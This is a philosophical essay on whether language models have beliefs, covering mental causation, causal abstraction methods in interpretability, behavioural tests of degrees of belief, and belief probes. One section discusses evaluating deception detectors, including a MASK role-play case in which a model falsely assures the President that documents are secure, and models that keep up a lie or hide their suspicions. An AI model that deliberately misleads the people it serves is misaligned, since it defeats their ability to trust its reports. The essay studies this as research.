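Suppose Ada notices that it is raining, and this causes her arm to move towards her umbrella. By premise 2, a strict law covers the two events. By premise 3, that law doesn't describe the first event as an act of noticing. Davidson thought that only physics could supply strict laws, so the event must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

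Davidson had earlier given the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of one newspaper, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of another. There is no law that events reported on page 5 cause events reported on page 13. But the hurricane is a physical event, and physical laws cover it whatever page it is reported on.

His reason for premise 3 was that interpreters have to make rational sense of a person as a whole, and physicists have no such standard to meet when they attribute mass or charge. If we used a law to infer beliefs directly from brain states, the results could conflict with the interpretation that makes best sense of the person.

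The argument doesn't identify the physical event, and it covers events rather than standing beliefs. Premise 2 is also doubtful, since we often know what caused something without knowing any strict law. The premise is easier to accept for a network, because exact rules determine each activation. Some researchers try to read beliefs off these activations. A method that did so correctly 95 per cent of the time would not refute Davidson, because he ruled out only strict laws linking the mental to the physical.

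Critics object that Davidson's view makes an event's mental properties irrelevant to what it causes. Fred Dretske pointed out that when a soprano's singing shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness matter, but the meaning of the words doesn't. Similarly, when Ada notices rain and her arm moves, her noticing may cause the movement only because of its physical properties. Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them. But we also want to know whether it mattered that Ada noticed rain and not sunshine.

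### Can a belief make a difference?

Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into a general argument, which he developed in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). The argument applies to a model as follows.

1. Suppose that judging the tower to be in Paris causes the model to output "Paris".
2. The judgement supervenes on some physical property *P*, such as a pattern of activation.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here, *P* is enough to produce the output.
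4. Making the judgement is not the same property as having *P*, because another system could make it without *P*.
5. An event doesn't have two distinct sufficient causes at once, except in cases like two assassins whose bullets strike at the same moment.
6. The output isn't like that, because the judgement depends on *P* and the two bullets are independent.
7. So *P* causes the output and the judgement does not.

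Kim thought we could save mental causation only by giving up step 4, which means reducing the mental property to a physical one. Lewis makes this reduction separately for each kind of system, so he identifies the judgement in this model with the state that plays the judgement's role in this model. Philosophers who identify belief with the role itself have to reject another step, usually step 5.

Kim's argument may rule out too many causes, including activations. An activation of 3 depends on voltages in the chip, and a different chip could produce the same activation with different voltages. By the same reasoning, the voltages would cause the output instead of the activation. Kim denied that his argument applies to every science, pointing out that a large object has powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can crush things that none of its molecules could. But this doesn't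 obviously exempt activations from the argument, because the activation and the voltages are properties of the same circuits.

James Woodward's interventionist account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), gives another reason to reject step 5. On this account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* in suitable circumstances. Suppose a network carries *S* as the sum of two units' activations, and its output unit adds that sum to *c*. If *c* is 3, the output is 12 whether the activations are 4 and 5 or 2 and 7. The exact activations are sufficient for the output, but they include details that make no difference to it. *S* is the better variable to cite as the cause, because changing *S* changes the output, while changing only how *S* is divided between the two units does not. Stephen Yablo made a similar point in 1992 about a pigeon trained to peck at red things. If it pecks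 at a scarlet triangle, the triangle's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet does.

Kim could answer that this tells us which cause is useful to cite, not what produces the output. We also can't change *S* while holding both units fixed, but an interventionist can reply that we shouldn't expect to, since *S* is the sum of the two activations. The exclusion argument shows that *S* isn't an extra force acting alongside the units, but an engineer who says that a belief caused an answer needn't claim that the belief is such a force.

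This reply works only if all the physical forms of a higher-level state have the same relevant effects. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave total cholesterol as a case where they don't. Total cholesterol includes both LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they took to lower it. We can't say what raising the total would do until we know which kind has increased. Similarly, if activations of 4 and 5 led to an output of 12, but 2 and 7 led to 14, we couldn't predict the output from knowing only that *S* is 9.

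### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes this condition precise. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. To intervene on a variable, we override its rule, for example by fixing its value. A neural network is a large causal model with a variable for each unit, and a proposed algorithm is a smaller one, in this case with the rules *S* = *a* + *b* and output = *S* + *c*.

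To compare the two, we need a map τ from states of the network to states of the small model, and a map ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ)),

where *L* is the low-level network, *H* the high-level model and *i* any intervention we are considering. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same state as if we translate the intervention and run the small model.

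*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, gives each high-level variable its own group of units and a rule for determining its value from those units. The groups can't overlap, but some units may belong to none of them.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test such a claim with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input and replaces part of its state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. For our adding network, the test has four steps.

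1. Run the base input (1, 2, 3). Now *h*₁ = 3, *h*₂ = 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run the source input (4, 5, 6). Now *h*₁ = 9, *h*₂ = 6 and the output is 15.
3. Run the base input again, but replace *h*₁ with 9, its value on the source input.
4. Compare the outputs. The small model predicts 9 + 3 = 12, and the network outputs 12.

If *h*₁ had no effect, the output would still be 6. If it carried the complete total, the output would be 15.

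One successful test isn't enough, especially with this pair of inputs. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so a network that adds *b* and *c* first would also give 12 if we transplanted its sum (1 + 5 + 6). Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the hypotheses, because transplanting *a* + *b* still gives 12 but transplanting *b* + *c* gives 15. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, and Geiger and colleagues require a match on every pair. In larger networks, researchers usually test a sample and report the proportion that match, called interchange intervention accuracy. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the hypothesis on the pairs tested but doesn't prove an exact or constructive abstraction.

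A network can get a perfect score on this test without adding *a* and *b* separately. Suppose it copies *a*, *b* and *c* onto three hidden units and adds all three in one step. Transplanting the first two units replaces *a* + *b* and gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs. This shows only that those units carry enough information to determine *a* + *b*. To tell whether the network has done the addition, we would also have to check whether we can still transplant *a* without *b* at that point. In the copying network we can, but in the original one we can't, because *h*₁ holds only their sum.

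Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared hypotheses like these in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could transplant each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, "*a* + *b* first" did better than the other two orders but was only partly accurate. They think this order did best because the model processes text from left to right, so it can use *a* when it processes *b* but can't yet use *c*.

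Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and they combined several small models to cover different cases. The combination was more accurate when they left more inputs unexplained. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also separates the inputs a proposed algorithm fits from those it doesn't, to find out what distinguishes them. A belief report could likewise describe a model correctly when users ask a question in English but not when they ask in French.

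### Vehicles that are not groups of neurons

Now consider a network that mixes *S* and *c* in both hidden units:

*h*₁ = *a* + *b* − *c*, *h*₂ = *a* + *b* + 3*c*, output = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2.

It still adds correctly, but no transplant of whole units gives 12.

| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Source input (4, 5, 6) | 3 | 27 | 15 |
| Base with *h*₁ from the source | 3 | 12 | 7.5 |
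| Base with *h*₂ from the source | 0 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Base with *S* from the source | 6 | 18 | 12 |

The last row works because we can recover both quantities from the units: *S* = (3*h*₁ + *h*₂)/4 and *c* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/4. Adding 6 to each unit raises *S* from 3 to 9 and leaves *c* at 3. The vehicle for "*S* is 9" is the whole set of activations for which 3*h*₁ + *h*₂ = 36, not either unit on its own.

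Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a change of coordinates a "translation". On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Researchers often look for translations with distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of activation space so that interchange interventions have the effects expected from the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method. In one network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, no grouping of units matched the expected algorithm, but a rotation did.

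Vehicles can be more abstract still. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that receives two pairs of items and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One component computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four items. No component computes whether the second pair matches, but we can still intervene as if one did. To make the circuit treat the second pair as matching, we make the answer component output the same value as the component for the first pair. To make it treat the second pair as not matching, we make the answer component output the opposite value. These interventions change how a component works rather than just setting its value, so the vehicle is better understood as an operation on the circuit than as a group of its parts.

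Ramsey and colleagues argue that networks with shared storage have no separate beliefs. In the mixed network, both hidden units carry both *S* and *c*, but we can change *S* without changing *c*. Two states can therefore be functionally discrete even though they share every unit. However, we had to choose new coordinates to show this, and the result means little if we can choose any coordinates we like.

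### How a wall could run a word processor

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Suppose such a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different physical states in the same time. If we let A stand for the rock's first and third states, and B for its second and fourth, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules must match the program's structure.

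Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock implements the machine only if it would also go through the right states given different inputs, and if different components of the machine's state correspond to different parts of the rock. Interchange interventions test requirements like these by changing one part of a network's state and checking the effect.

But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such tests are still too easy to pass if the map can be as complicated as we like. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map makes the network pass every interchange test for that algorithm, provided that there are countably many inputs, every hidden layer retains enough information to identify the input, every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's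 layers.

This happens because a complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from the hidden state, calculate any quantity the algorithm uses and treat that quantity as a new coordinate. When we change the coordinate, the map turns the result back into a hidden state, and it can produce one that leads to the predicted output even if the network never used the quantity.

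Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first registers the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights, but accuracy was low when a map was tested on names absent from its training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance during training.

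### More than one good explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a single network. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

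Méloux and colleagues also looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. These are tiny networks on toy tasks, and the researchers found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four. But fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in their size experiments had exactly one perfect minimal mapping.

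There is some evidence of the same problem in small pretrained language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that require two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. In one model, replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question asking for the country changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". For many questions, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each shift the model's preference in this way. Yavuz inferred this from the model's scores for the two answers and didn't check what text the model would produce when each group was replaced. If the result holds up, "the neurons that make the model answer Paris" may not refer to a single group, much as Lewis's definition gives no single answer when two states fit a role equally well.

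### Which maps should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, like the one for the mixed network. Sutter and colleagues suggest using them when we have reason to think a network encodes the relevant information linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch activations. But some small networks encode information non-linearly, and linear maps can find connections that a network doesn't use.

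Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Parasite Features*. In English, the subject's number, not its gender, determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". Suppose we give a language model an extra unit that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb's number.

Suppose the gender unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The combined direction lies at 45 degrees to each. If we copy the position along it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, both values rise by 3. The number value goes from −1 to 2, so the model produces "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false connections in pretrained models on grammatical agreement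 and two-digit addition tasks.

Another proposal is to require a map to work on new inputs, which rules out the maps that failed on unfamiliar names. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a very permissive notion of implementation is still useful, because we can learn from even a strange map how to control a system. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. If a child compares shapes and faces by a general method, an explanation in terms of that method should let us predict that the child will succeed with arrows too.

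Even the map that linked gender to verbs would generalise to new sentences, as long as the added unit kept registering gender. To reject it, we have to check whether information about gender reaches the verb when nobody is intervening. Méloux and colleagues consider a related requirement, that an explanation should account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

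Other philosophers would accept only "natural" maps, or only those that fit an independent theory of content. Neither proposal helps much until we know which maps are natural or which theory of content is right. A practical check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If it scores just as well there, the original score is no evidence about what training produced.

### What this means for a belief report

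We can treat "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as part of a high-level causal model. Let *T* be the city where the model takes the tower to be. *T* affects the model's answers, the directions it gives and the restaurants it recommends near the tower. The sentence is then true if *T* has the value "Paris" and a suitable map links *T* to states of the network so that changing those states has the effects the causal model predicts.

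A report of this kind requires an inner state that plays the role of the belief. If we can also change *T* without changing the model's belief about where the Colosseum is, the model has separate states for the two beliefs, even if they share all their neurons. The report doesn't specify which neurons are involved. Two networks could need quite different maps and still share the causal structure that *T* describes.

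All of this depends on limiting which maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, nearly any network that gives the right answers has an inner state for *T*. Requiring an inner state would then add almost nothing to requiring correct behaviour, and a claim about separate beliefs would be just as easy to satisfy. An engineer who wants to make a claim about the mechanism therefore has to specify which maps count, or at least have some in mind.

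Interchange interventions are also difficult to use on standing beliefs. To transplant a different value of *T*, we need a source input on which the model takes the tower to be somewhere else. A prompt that says the tower is in Rome might work, but the model may only be supposing this for the sake of the conversation. If the model believes that the tower is in Paris whatever the input, there is no other value to transplant, and researchers have to change the weights or construct new activations.

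## Whether behaviour alone can support claims about belief in language models

We can also test a belief report without looking inside the network. On the interpretationist view, a model has a belief if attributing it helps us predict what the model will do, so we can attribute a belief and check how accurate the predictions are. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They leave open whether interpretationists are right about what belief is.

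### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder chose three tasks in which a model has evidence about a yes-or-no fact but can't be sure of it.

- The model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and so on. Does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- The model reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who among them is a werewolf. Is a certain player, say Jamie, a werewolf?
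- The model reads the materials for a social-science experiment with two conditions. Will the average response be higher in condition A than in condition B?

There were 500 cases for each task and 16 prompts for each case. In three prompts, the model had to judge how likely the fact was, as a number, on a five-point scale, or by choosing between five ranges. In another, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, it had to make decisions with stated terms, in three framings. For example, in one framing the model was told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. In another, it was told that missing a case would be four times as bad as a needless screening. In the third, it was offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. If the probability is *p*, the bet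 is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 0.2. Someone who only cared about the average result would therefore switch from no to yes at 20 per cent in all three framings.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that for each case the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. They couldn't observe *z*, so they inferred it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, with 1 for yes, they assumed that

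logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. They fitted α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α/β, and β determines how sharply it switches from one to the other.

Suppose that, for the prompt about costs, α is 2.77 and β is 2, so the switch is at *z* = 0.2. For a patient with *z* = 0.3, logit(*z*) is −0.85, and 2.77 + 2 × (−0.85) = 1.07. The probability that the model says yes is then 1/(1 + *e*^−1.07), or about three in four. For a patient with *z* = 0.1, it is about one in six. If β were 8 and the switch stayed at 0.2, the model would say yes to screening the first patient 99 per cent of the time and the second almost never.

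### Why the equation has to be simple

Without a restriction like this one, a single number could encode any behaviour. Suppose a model answers the thirteen yes-or-no prompts by tossing a coin. We can write 1 for each yes and 0 for each no, string the digits together after a decimal point, and call the result *z*. If the rule for each prompt reads off that prompt's digit, *z* reproduces all thirteen answers. But *z* isn't a degree of belief, because a slightly higher *z* could turn any of the answers from yes to no. Causal abstraction had the same problem, because complicated maps could make nearly any network match any algorithm.

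Smolin and Wilder took their restriction from decision theory. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had worked out conditions a reported belief must meet to explain the choices of an agent that roughly pursues some goal, even when we don't know the goal. As the reported probability of an outcome rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that suit that outcome. The report must also include everything relevant that the agent knows about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30 per cent chance of having a disease but orders tests for only half of them. If the patients it chose to test turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that its reports left out. In diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models did leave information out, though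 the strongest ones left out little.

They also had to assume that the model's goals don't depend on the evidence it sees. Otherwise we could explain every choice without mentioning beliefs, by saying that the model likes to order tests for patients with this profile.

### How well the predictions worked

For the most capable models, the predictions reached a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Smolin and Wilder got these results both when they predicted the thirteen decisions from the three answers about likelihood and when they predicted those three answers from the decisions. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores roughly followed a general ranking of the models' capabilities.

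In these tests, Smolin and Wilder had already seen how the model responded to the same prompts in other cases. They then tried to predict answers to a framing or a task that they had left out when fitting the equation. To do this they used the same α and β for every framing and added the threshold τ that each prompt stated or implied:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)].

For example, the researchers could fit the equation to decisions about kidney disease and Werewolf and use it to predict decisions about experiments. For the best models, the concordance was close to 1 even when both the framing and the task were new, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Weaker models became much harder to predict. This is better evidence than the earlier scores, because an observer who had only learned a model's habits with particular prompts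 couldn't have made these predictions.

Using a more flexible equation, or two numbers for *z*, brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked once had over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the *z* that the researchers inferred from all the other answers.

Weaker models often switched from no to yes at different values of *z* in different framings. Many needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, since their answers rise and fall with *z* in every framing but don't share a scale. The comparison between beliefs and temperatures fits well here, because Smolin and Wilder fixed the scale of *z* themselves by assuming that a model's reported probability equals *z* on average. They could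 have multiplied logit(*z*) by any positive number and divided β by the same number without changing the predicted decisions.

The high scores don't require a sophisticated mechanism. A hospital's risk calculator that works out a probability from a patient's profile and compares it with a threshold would score perfectly on the kidney task. It couldn't be used to play Werewolf, so the transfer between tasks matters. The prompts also required written reasoning before each answer, so a model could calculate a probability in writing and then apply the stated rule to it. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a usable answer to all 16 prompts. Most models kept nearly all their cases, but Llama 3.1 70B kept only 63 per cent of its Werewolf cases, and the discarded ones may have been less orderly.

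The tasks also leave out most of what we call belief. In each one, the model forms an opinion about a case the prompt has just described and makes a single decision. Smolin and Wilder didn't test standing beliefs, which the model brings to a conversation, such as the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

### Training a model to be coherent

Small language models can be very incoherent. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six of them on cases from 20 datasets. In one case a student has failed every course, and the model must decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support has the lower expected cost if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 40 per cent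 and still does nothing is acting against its own estimate. When the researchers asked for an answer without written reasoning, every model made decisions that conflicted with its own estimates between a quarter and a half of the time. The models also changed their estimates when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence about the student was the same.

The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its own original estimates with the decisions those estimates called for. Both faults became much less common, including in subject areas left out of the training. But the models transferred the decision rule less well to new descriptions of the costs, and some of the models that reasoned in writing did worse on these descriptions after training than before.

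An interpretationist can say that this training brought the models closer to having beliefs, or gave them beliefs that are easier to identify. Someone who thinks a belief is a separate inner state will want to know what changed inside the models. The training may have connected an existing estimate to the decision, or taught the models to produce matching outputs. The poor transfer to new descriptions suggests that some models learned a narrower procedure than the general rule.

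A model can also handle talk about belief correctly without reasoning about what anyone believes. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but sounds absurd when said sincerely, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 12 models they tested ranked such sentences as people do, above contradictions and below ordinary sentences. The models accepted the sentence much more readily when the speaker was reading its first half from a worksheet, so they hadn't just memorized that the wording was bad.

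But when Zheng and colleagues asked the models what they would say in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker must be in to say each sentence, the two sets of answers didn't match. In their written reasoning, the models mostly applied a memorised rule about Moore's paradox, and some named Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases. The researchers found this out from the models' outputs, which suggests that a wider behavioural test can sometimes correct a misleading one.

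### Lying, acting and changing one's mind

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) accept an account of belief much like Dennett's but find it hard to apply to language models. They wanted to evaluate deception detectors, methods for telling when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. Evaluating a detector requires transcripts that researchers know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest.

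Whether a transcript is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes. If a model tells a tourist that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is lying if it believes the tower is in Paris, but only mistaken if it believes what it says. The strategic deception that most concerns Smith and colleagues also requires the model to be trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some result. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We could learn more by watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical.

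Language models readily play parts, which makes it harder to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. In one example from the MASK tests, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed any of this was happening. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. When the researchers told the model to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always said that it was Gemini.

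Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then usually kept claiming to be Qwen, even after they told it to stop role-playing. They think the instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. They argue that it wasn't just obeying, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect.

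That argument isn't decisive, because even a model that only follows instructions might treat the two prompts differently. "Stop role-playing" cancels an instruction to pretend but not a plain statement of who the model is. A better reason is Smith and colleagues' informal finding that plausible identities last and obviously fictional ones don't. We would expect this difference if the model weighs the prompt's claims against what it already takes to be true.

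Researchers often ask a model a question in one conversation and conclude that it is lying if it gives a different answer in another. That conclusion is wrong if the second prompt changed the model's belief. Asking more questions in the second conversation may not help, since a model keeping up a lie would also try to answer consistently.

Smolin and Wilder's method has the same weakness. Suppose something in a prompt leads a model to hide its suspicions about Jamie in all 16 of its answers. The method would infer a low *z* and predict the answers well, but *z* would measure what the model was pretending to believe.

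Their tasks avoid this problem because most of the prompts say what is at stake, and nothing in them gives the model an obvious reason to mislead anyone. If we know what someone wants and see what they do, we can often work out what they believe. This works with animals because we have a fair idea of what they want, but we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In an ordinary conversation the model also only produces text, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write software or carry out other tasks, whose actions could contradict their words, but warn that behaviour in realistic settings can be just as hard to explain.

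### Which thing holds the belief?

In the White House story, the agent believes that there has been a breach, but Gemini may not believe that there are any documents. To decide whether anyone has lied, we need to say whose beliefs we are describing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses several candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights that every conversation shares | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
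| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The conversation may switch to another model |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another | The believer may be spread over several models |
| Persona | A character that the model adopts | It can change partway through a conversation |

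Goldstein and Chalmers tie the believer to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, but they also take seriously two views on which personas help distinguish one mind from another. Their defence responds to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that a transformer also draws heavily on its earlier activations. In Llama 3 70B, each prediction made after 100 tokens uses 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 for each of 80 layers and 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

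These links affect the model's next output. But another copy of the same model could rebuild all the earlier activations from the transcript, so the transcript and weights together determine everything the activations contain. Birch could say that the links are just how the model uses its transcript.

Smolin and Wilder's branching test relies on this kind of copying. They asked a model to reason in writing about each case five times, without requiring it to state a probability. They then gave each piece of reasoning back to the model five times and asked for a probability. They used 30 cases in each task and tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

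Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces. Differences in reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in a model's answers to a single case. For example, if the average answers for different pieces of reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers that followed each piece varied around their average by the same amount, the reasoning would account for 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5 of the variance.

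In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning for every case. They could usually predict a model's answers best from other answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning often helped too. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one running instance rather than to the model in general. They don't claim to have settled whether the instance or the model is the believer.

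The experiment couldn't settle the question, because a person who thinks about a case on two different days may also reach two estimates, and we don't conclude that there are two people. It does show that to report a model's opinion of Jamie accurately, we have to say which text the model has just produced. We probably wouldn't have to do this when reporting where the model believes the Eiffel Tower is, unless a prompt had changed that belief. The experiment didn't vary the model's persona, so it provides no evidence about whether Gemini and its secret service agent persona have separate beliefs.

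### What the results say about the rival accounts

These results are most useful to interpretationists. If they are right about belief, the strongest models have beliefs about the cases in these tasks, because attributing a single degree of belief to a model predicts many of its decisions, including decisions of a new kind. The gradual improvement from weak models to strong ones also fits Dennett's view that belief has no sharp starting point. On Schwitzgebel's account, the weaker models look like in-between cases of belief.

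Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also decline to say whether a belief must rest on a particular kind of internal state. Their data don't require one. They inferred *z* from 16 separate answers, each of which began with its own written reasoning, and did not find it as a state in a network. A functionalist in Lewis's style can reasonably expect something in the model to explain why those answers agree, but that might only be a tendency to reason in the same way from the same evidence. On Egan's view, the results don't yet show that the model represents a probability, because nobody has identified a vehicle for that representation. The results also don't resolve the objection about a machine that looks up its answers.

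The results don't bear on whether beliefs are separate states either. Suppose a model has two reasons to suspect Jamie: she avoided taking a side, and she voted against an innocent player. Its *z* might be 0.7 whether it relied on one of these facts or both, so we can't use *z* to answer the kind of question we asked about Clouseau.

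## Whether trained networks contain states that match belief reports

Smolin and Wilder didn't look for a state inside the model that corresponds to the degree of belief they inferred. Other researchers have looked inside networks for states that match particular reports, such as "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They need a standard for what counts as a match, because some activation varies with almost any feature of a text, and most of these variations have nothing to do with belief.

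### What a state has to do

In 2023, Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. We can illustrate them with a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained that year on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. The network learned to continue lists of moves without being given a board as input.

1. The pattern carries information about what it represents. Li and colleagues trained probes that could tell from the activations whether a black disc was on square e4. For Goldstein and Levinstein, this is information in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire.
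2. The network uses the information. When the researchers changed the pattern for a black disc on e4 into the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white disc.
3. The pattern can misrepresent. After the change, it was the pattern for a white disc, although the moves so far had put a black one on e4.

The second result matters most, since Chalmers notes that correlations like the first are easy to find. Philosophers disagree about whether we need the third criterion. Harding wanted misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for belief, because anything that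 marks claims as true or false could mark one wrongly.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees. Suppose we find a state that seems to mark "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true.

1. Accuracy: the same kind of mark should mostly accompany true claims on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers.
2. Coherence: if the model marks this claim as true, it should mark "the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" as false and treat rewordings alike. The mark should also work for combinations, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome".
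3. Uniformity: we should be able to read the mark in the same way whether the claim is about cities, numbers or plants.
4. Use: the model should rely on the mark when it produces text. If we switch the mark to "false", its advice to tourists should get worse.

No single condition is enough to show that a network's state matches a belief report. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that had learned only to associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris would classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" the same way. Coherence alone doesn't help much either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

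Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly for the researcher's convenience, and that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. They also say that many accounts of belief don't require inner states. They looked inside the model because they doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results have since weakened that doubt.

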